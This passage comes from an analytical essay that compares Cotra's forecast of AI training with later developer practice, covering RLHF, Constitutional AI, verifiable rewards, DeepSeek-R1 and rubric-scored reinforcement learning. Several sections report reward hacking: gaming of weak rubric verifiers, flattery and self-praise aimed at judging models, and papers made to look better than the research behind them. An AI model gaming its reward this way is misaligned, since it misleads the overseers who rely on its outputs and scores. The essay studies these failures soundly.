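Suppose an expert needs four hours to assess a paper, so that comparing two takes eight. Collecting 21,500 comparisons, the number collected for WebGPT, would then take 172,000 hours, or about 86 years of full-time work, compared with 3,600 hours for WebGPT. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $17 million, which a large AI company could easily pay.

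If the rater also watches a recording of each 35-week project at ten times normal speed, each comparison takes 278 hours, and the whole set takes about 6 million hours and costs roughly $600 million. That is slightly more than Mercor pays its experts in a year, based on reported payments. Raters could save time by sampling parts of the recording or using an AI assistant, and a reward model trained on the comparisons could score many more episodes. Even so, a company in a hurry would be tempted to judge only the paper, and a model can make a paper look better than the research behind it.

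### METR's time horizons

METR has tracked the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and its numbers are easy to mistake for episode lengths. Its "time horizon" is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. Three quantities in this debate have similar names or units:

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
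| Episode length | Steps in one training attempt | More than 10,000 tokens for training on long reasoning, by Ord's estimate |
| Effective horizon length | Data processed before training can tell whether a change helped | About one subjective second for predicting text |
| METR's time horizon | Human working time of the tasks that a model completes half the time | 214 minutes for GPT-5 |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In its table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series from 2019. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) then described a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

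In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The test would give much the same result for a true horizon of 20 hours as for one of 200.

A model fails about half the tasks at its 50% horizon, and a company that wants a model to work without supervision would need a much higher success rate. METR's tasks are also mostly software and research engineering with clear scoring, and a project's maintainers may reject a fix that passes automatic tests.

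The time horizon also doesn't directly measure the length of training tasks. A model might succeed at a 16-hour task after practising only on one-hour tasks. Human working time doesn't show how many steps the model takes, either. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million output tokens to do METR tasks that take people an hour and a half, or about 185 tokens per second of human work. If each token counts as a timestep, five such attempts contain as many timesteps as the 35-week project. Developers could therefore reach Cotra's "many millions of timesteps" with tasks that take a person a day.

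According to the AI Futures Project, people usually do better on a hard task if they spend longer on it, while a model's score on a task beyond its horizon levels off as it gets more time. Longer episodes help only if the model can use the extra steps to find and correct its mistakes.

### Long tasks that are cheap to check

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes software tasks on which models do make good use of extra time. A program can check these tasks easily and cheaply, and they need few new ideas. Redwood tentatively estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Redwood had expected a gap of about four times, and it considered a gap of more than 100 times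 plausible.

This is because the model can check its own work. It writes a set of tests, works on the program until more of them pass, and then improves the tests. Mistakes rarely ruin the program because a later test usually catches them. Easy checking also helps developers during training, when they can reward the model automatically. Redwood thought performance dropped most between tasks that models can check themselves and tasks that only the developers can check, with a smaller further drop for tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

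Redwood used a program that coordinated several models to try two software projects that it estimated would take people between 3 and 30 working years. After one to two hours of human guidance at the start, the models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them with little supervision. The code was of low quality, and the models tended to stop too early and pick the wrong priorities. Redwood expected the horizon at 90% success to be closer to hours or days than months. It did not fully describe the projects, so outsiders cannot check its estimates.

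This evidence favours Cotra's August view over the episodes in her July essay. Redwood wrote that developers generally don't have the resources to train models on episodes as large as the longest real jobs, but that transfer from smaller jobs might not be very difficult. If so, a developer can get months of work from a model without training it in months-long episodes, at least where the work comes with good tests.

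Redwood's attempt to improve an AI system that experts had already optimised went less well. The models made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to slightly more than a week. They were poor at finding ideas, choosing which ones to pursue and dividing their time, and they spent most of their effort on small adjustments. Redwood suspected that this kind of judgment improves mainly through pretraining or reinforcement learning in the same field, and does not carry over well between fields.

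Long projects may also be hard to learn because few records of them exist. *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that the shortage of data showing people reasoning through months-long projects could delay very capable AI by years or even decades, and criticises *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, for overlooking it. The shortage is easiest to get around in code with good tests, because a model can generate its own long projects and check whether they work. The research that Cotra had in mind, in which someone notices an odd result and spends months finding out what caused it, leaves few complete records and offers no test to run along the way.

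## Did developers follow the recipe after 2022?

Developers kept most of the recipe but changed the source of the reward. They still pretrain a large general model and then improve it with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. For the chat assistants of 2022, the reward came from people comparing answers. By 2025, most of the reward for the best-documented leading model came from programs that checked its answers, and another model did much of the remaining judging.

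Cotra expected a mixture of human and automatic reward, so developers' use of automatic checks doesn't count against her forecast. But she also expected human feedback "to play an essential role", which is harder to reconcile with what developers did next.

### Human preferences and AI feedback, 2022–2023

The chat assistants of 2022 and 2023 come closest to her description. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and then ChatGPT, on contractors' rankings of answers. Meta collected more than a million human judgments for the chat version of Llama 2, released in July 2023, and used them in much the same way.

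Even then, models were taking over some of the judging. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI added a second reward from GPT-4 itself. Copies of the model classified replies according to written instructions, for example as proper refusals or as harmful advice.

Anthropic had gone further in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). A model answered a provocative request, criticised its own answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The model then wrote pairs of answers to new requests, and a model picked the one in each pair that better fitted one of the principles. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on people's comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

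In AI feedback, a model's judgment replaces a person's in setting the reward. People still decide what counts as good, but they do so by writing a short list of principles instead of reading thousands of replies. This makes labels far cheaper, and crowdworkers don't have to read harmful text all day. However, every comparison now shares the judging model's biases.

### Answers that a program can check

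In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a known right answer, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward if the result is correct, so the reward requires no judgment of quality. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) credits the term to Lambert and colleagues, who used the method to train Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024. They trained the model by imitation, then on preferences between answers, and finally with verifiable rewards on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program could check, such as a minimum number of words.

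Verifiable rewards work only where someone has already found the answer or can write a test for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes this as their central limit.

In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said that it had taught the model to reason this way through large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model's performance kept improving with more of that training. The company did not disclose the tasks, the reward rules or the role people played in the training.

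Four months later DeepSeek published the training method of R1, a model with scores similar to o1's. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and o1 solved 79.2%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a leading reasoning model learned from reward, which the public can only guess at for o1.

### DeepSeek-R1, step by step

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, much of it mathematics and code. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from this base. It skipped imitation training because it thought human examples might limit the ways of reasoning that a model discovers.

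DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check: 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

An answer could earn two rewards, which had equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

A mathematics answer earned an accuracy reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Code had to pass hidden tests. A format reward went to answers that placed the reasoning and the final answer inside the right markers. No reward depended on whether the reasoning was sensible.

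For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared them with one another. It is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and it computes an advantage for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct format. The accuracy rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6 and becomes less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. So the method depends on a pretrained model that already solves hard problems occasionally, just as Alex needed some initial ability that reward could strengthen.

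DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Its score on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics collection rose from about 55% to about 90%. Its answers also grew longer without anyone asking for that, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The model had learned to go back over its work, because answers in which it did so were right more often.

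But R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in a single line of reasoning, its output was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, starting again from V3-Base.

| Stage | What the model learned from | AIME 2024 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | Rule-based rewards only | 77.9% | 53.6% |
| 1. Imitation | A few thousand solutions, rewritten to be readable | 59.0% | 77.0% |
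| 2. Reinforcement learning | Rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| 3. Imitation | About 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| 4. Reinforcement learning | Rule-based rewards, with reward models added for the last 400 of 1,700 steps | 79.8% | 92.3% |

Arena-Hard is a test in which GPT-4 judges answers to open-ended requests. The first imitation stage made the model better at conversation but worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards then recovered most of the loss. The language reward in that stage was the share of words in the right language. This reward made the model slightly worse at coding, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read.

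DeepSeek estimates that all the training after pretraining the base model took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes the pay of the people who prepared the data. Rater time is usually an important cost in RLHF, but here rules did most of the scoring without raters.

### Where people remained in R1's training

Human preferences affect R1's reward only at the end of training, and only indirectly. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by its own V3 model rather than by people. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers swapped at random, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts and replies, labeled according to written safety guidelines.

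DeepSeek stopped training on the helpfulness reward model after 400 steps because more training led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its trainers wanted. In one run, the reward kept climbing while the model got worse at programming contests. For the same reason, DeepSeek chose not to use any learned reward model for reasoning tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that was later updated to cover R1, adds that preference rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

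R1's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6% to 92.3% in the last stage of training. DeepSeek's V3 had judged the training pairs with that test's prompt format, so R1 may partly have learned to write answers that such a judge rates highly. Human votes are better evidence. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena with o1 and a Google model, after the site adjusted for differences in style.

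People had more influence on the training examples than on the reward. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a model rewrote more of it the same way, and people checked the results. Annotators also checked the reasoning that a model had added to examples of writing and general questions. DeepSeek admitted that it chose the style mostly for commercial reasons, since users like reasoning in the first person, and that the style might earn more trust than the model deserved. This is the kind of human judgment Cotra worried about, but the model learned it by imitation.

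The project led DeepSeek's researchers to believe that a pretrained model needs hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, "not large-scale human annotation". They limited the claim to tasks with a reliable check. They had none for writing, so they relied on human-made examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. For software engineering, they did little reinforcement learning because running the tests took so long, and R1 solved only 49.2% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, against 42.0% for V3.

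### Rubrics scored by models

From 2025, researchers tried to bring reinforcement learning to the work that R1's rules could not score. They broke the vague question of whether an answer is good into a list of specific criteria, called a rubric, and had a model check each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

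R = [Σ wₖgₖ (desired criteria) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (undesired criteria)] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and it is negative if the criterion describes something the answer should avoid. The judging model, or verifier, sets gₖ to 1 if it finds that the criterion holds and to 0 otherwise. The reward therefore lies between 0 and 1.

A rubric for the harvest report might have four criteria:

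- It leaves out the destroyed plots and explains why (weight 5).
- It states how uncertain the estimate is (weight 3).
- A farmer could follow the explanation (weight 2).
- It claims, without evidence, that the result holds in other regions (weight −2).

A report that handles the zeros properly and reads well, but gives no uncertainty and makes the unsupported claim, scores (5 + 2 + 0)/12, or about 0.58. If the model removes the claim, the score rises to 0.75. If it also adds the uncertainty, the score rises to 1.

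*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, "the answer is correct". Developers can also combine verifiable rewards with fuller rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which a mixture of checkable problems and rubric-scored questions did better than either alone. It also describes work in which rubrics penalised faulty steps in mathematics that checking only the final answer would have missed.

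Researchers have already applied rubrics to some work like Alex's. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent that practised reproducing published AI research while a model scored its attempts against rubrics, and its scores rose steadily during training. The researchers also replaced the benchmark's original judge with another model and found that three systems still ranked in the same order, which is a small test of a judge. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers scored each turn of an agent's work, for instance on whether it used a tool correctly and whether the turn produced useful information. The rate of faulty actions fell by about 20%. This resembles the process supervision that Ought had proposed, but with a model as the supervisor. The developers restricted this training to fairly easy tasks with short records, which are far from an episode that lasts for months.

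People can take part in rubric training by writing the criteria, by choosing the tasks and by auditing the scores.

Experts have written many rubrics for tests of professional work, and people could also write them for training. Models can also learn to write rubrics from people's choices. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), one model learned to write criteria for research reports and another, Qwen3-235B, applied them, so human preferences guided the reward only indirectly. Other rubrics are made without any human writing or ranking. For *RankBuffer* (2026), the researchers took seven answers to each question from Nectar, a public collection ranked by GPT-4. They gave a DeepSeek model the ranked answers, had it write three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5, and kept the rubric fixed throughout training.

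Model-written criteria may be good enough for this. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights learned to write rubrics for writing tasks from 19,000 examples generated by a larger model. Three writing models then revised their drafts using its rubrics. One did as well as it did with human-curated criteria, and the other two did slightly better. The third model's revisions scored 0.864, which was 0.026 higher than with the human-curated criteria, although they were worse at keeping to the right length. This experiment tested rubrics as advice for revision, which is easier than using them as a reward because a model following advice isn't rewarded for exploiting loopholes in it.

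People still choose the tasks in most of this work, though models increasingly help to filter them. Audits are the easiest part to neglect, because training can go ahead without them.

### Gaming the automatic judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured the effects of training without audits. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on medical and science questions, using rubrics and a cheap verifier, GPT-4o-mini. A panel of three stronger models from different companies read the same answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

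| Verifier used in training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the reward rose sharply while the panel's assessment improved much less and then levelled off. By the end, most of the improvement that the verifier rewarded was not real. The verifier often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims that the answers never made, or accepted answers that only matched the general topic. The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes, with the three kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

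Even with a better verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the model from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. In the harvest example, a report could earn every point and still contain a lot of false detail that no criterion mentioned.

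The panel is only a proxy, though its members agreed with medical and science graders about as well as such graders agree with one another. The "rejected" share counts only unanimous rejections, so the true share of wrong credit could well be higher. The models in training were also small. Still, the pattern closely resembles what Wen and colleagues found with human raters, whose approval rose while the answers got no better.

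How a model games the score depends on the kind of check. With rule-based checks, it tends to exploit the rules. With rubrics, it learns to produce what the judging model rewards, including flattery, praise of its own answer and length, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Further training does not fix this, according to *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, because an error that the verifier accepts earns the same reward as a correct answer and is reinforced just as much. The paper proposes having people check a sample of answers for correctness and adjusting the training accordingly. This worked in a simplified setting, and it would give people a small but important role in training.

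Developers had thus moved towards the kind of reward that, by Cotra's account, researchers distrusted more than human feedback. They had a practical reason, as DeepSeek found that fixed rules for mathematics and code were harder to exploit than a model trained to predict human preferences. Cotra's warning, however, was about rewards such as profit. A model can't alter the answer key of an algebra problem, so the safety of rule-based reward in R1's training is weak evidence of how safe it would be with money or power at stake.

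### What developers disclosed in 2026

Outsiders can learn much less about the newest systems, such as DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026. The company is open about pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger model has 1.6 trillion weights and trained on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3, with records of agents at work added partway through. The paper also outlines the later training. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for different fields, by imitation and then reinforcement learning, and merged their skills into one model through on-policy distillation. In this step, the single model writes its own answers and learns to match what the relevant expert would have written.

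DeepSeek's model documentation (2026) says that its research team produces question-and-answer pairs "manually or automatically", a small portion of them possibly based on users' input. It does not state the sources of reward or give any proportions. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists the collection and labelling of its training data as "Undisclosed". Kili Technology, a data-labelling firm, has written that V4 uses a generative reward model, meaning one that writes out its assessment, for tasks that are hard to verify, and that this reduces the need for human annotation. Kili sells annotation, so it has little commercial reason to say that customers need less of it.

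Developers of closed models reveal less. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 listed human feedback and Constitutional AI among the training methods without specifying how much each contributed. OpenAI did not describe the reward based on users' ratings that it had used to train an update to GPT-4o until after it withdrew the update. Neither company has published the mix of rewards behind its leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether human judgment makes up a large share or a tiny one.

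### The recipe, part by part

Developers have followed the first part of Cotra's recipe, one large pretrained general model, most closely. Leading developers still start this way, and R1-Zero's rapid progress depended on it. V4 fits a little less closely because DeepSeek trained specialists as an intermediate step, as Drexler might have expected, but it did so to produce one general model. DeepSeek also used models in more roles than Cotra described, as judges, writers of test cases and sources of examples.

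Reinforcement learning on top of pretraining matches the recipe just as clearly. R1 was trained by imitation first, and R1-Zero showed that a developer could skip that stage, though the output was somewhat less readable.

Developers have trained models on diverse tasks, as the recipe assumed, but unevenly. R1 had long reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science and logic, but only a few hundred steps on writing or role-play. Rubrics have since extended this kind of training to medicine, research reports and tool use, and developers buy environments for office work. The pace depends on the supply of tasks that can be scored, which favours short exercises with clear answers over the open-ended research that Cotra most wanted Alex to practise.

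Outcome rewards now matter more than she suggested, but the outcomes are mostly small, such as a test passing or a number matching. The methods published in 2025 and 2026 do not use anything like the real-world results she expected to determine rewards after deployment.

The recipe treats human judgment as the essential training signal, and this is the part developers followed least. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from automatic rewards alone, so by Cotra's definition it does not follow the recipe at all. R1 follows it only if a model's predictions of what people would prefer count as human feedback. Both fit Karnofsky's looser description, but nearly any model would.

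In the forecast's defense, people still decide what the model should do by choosing the problems, writing the guidelines and some of the rubrics, and rewriting the examples. GPT-4o shows that a developer could also return to training on users' direct approval at any time. But Cotra's argument about deception depended on a rater who looks at the model's work and can be fooled. In much of the newer training, that rater is a program or another model, and the person who wrote the criteria may never see the model's answers.

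### What later forecasts assumed

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional company whose methods look like an updated version of Magma's. The company pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, and it trains its model almost continuously by reinforcement learning on a growing collection of games, coding challenges and research tasks. Diverse tasks and reinforcement learning were both part of the 2022 recipe. People contribute mainly by providing demonstrations. The continuous training is closer to Cotra's mainline picture than to the single giant run in her story about Alex.

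The forecasts the group made in 2026 are less specific about who sets the reward. They are based largely on METR's time horizons and on estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. As long as the trend continues, this kind of forecast doesn't depend on who sets the reward.
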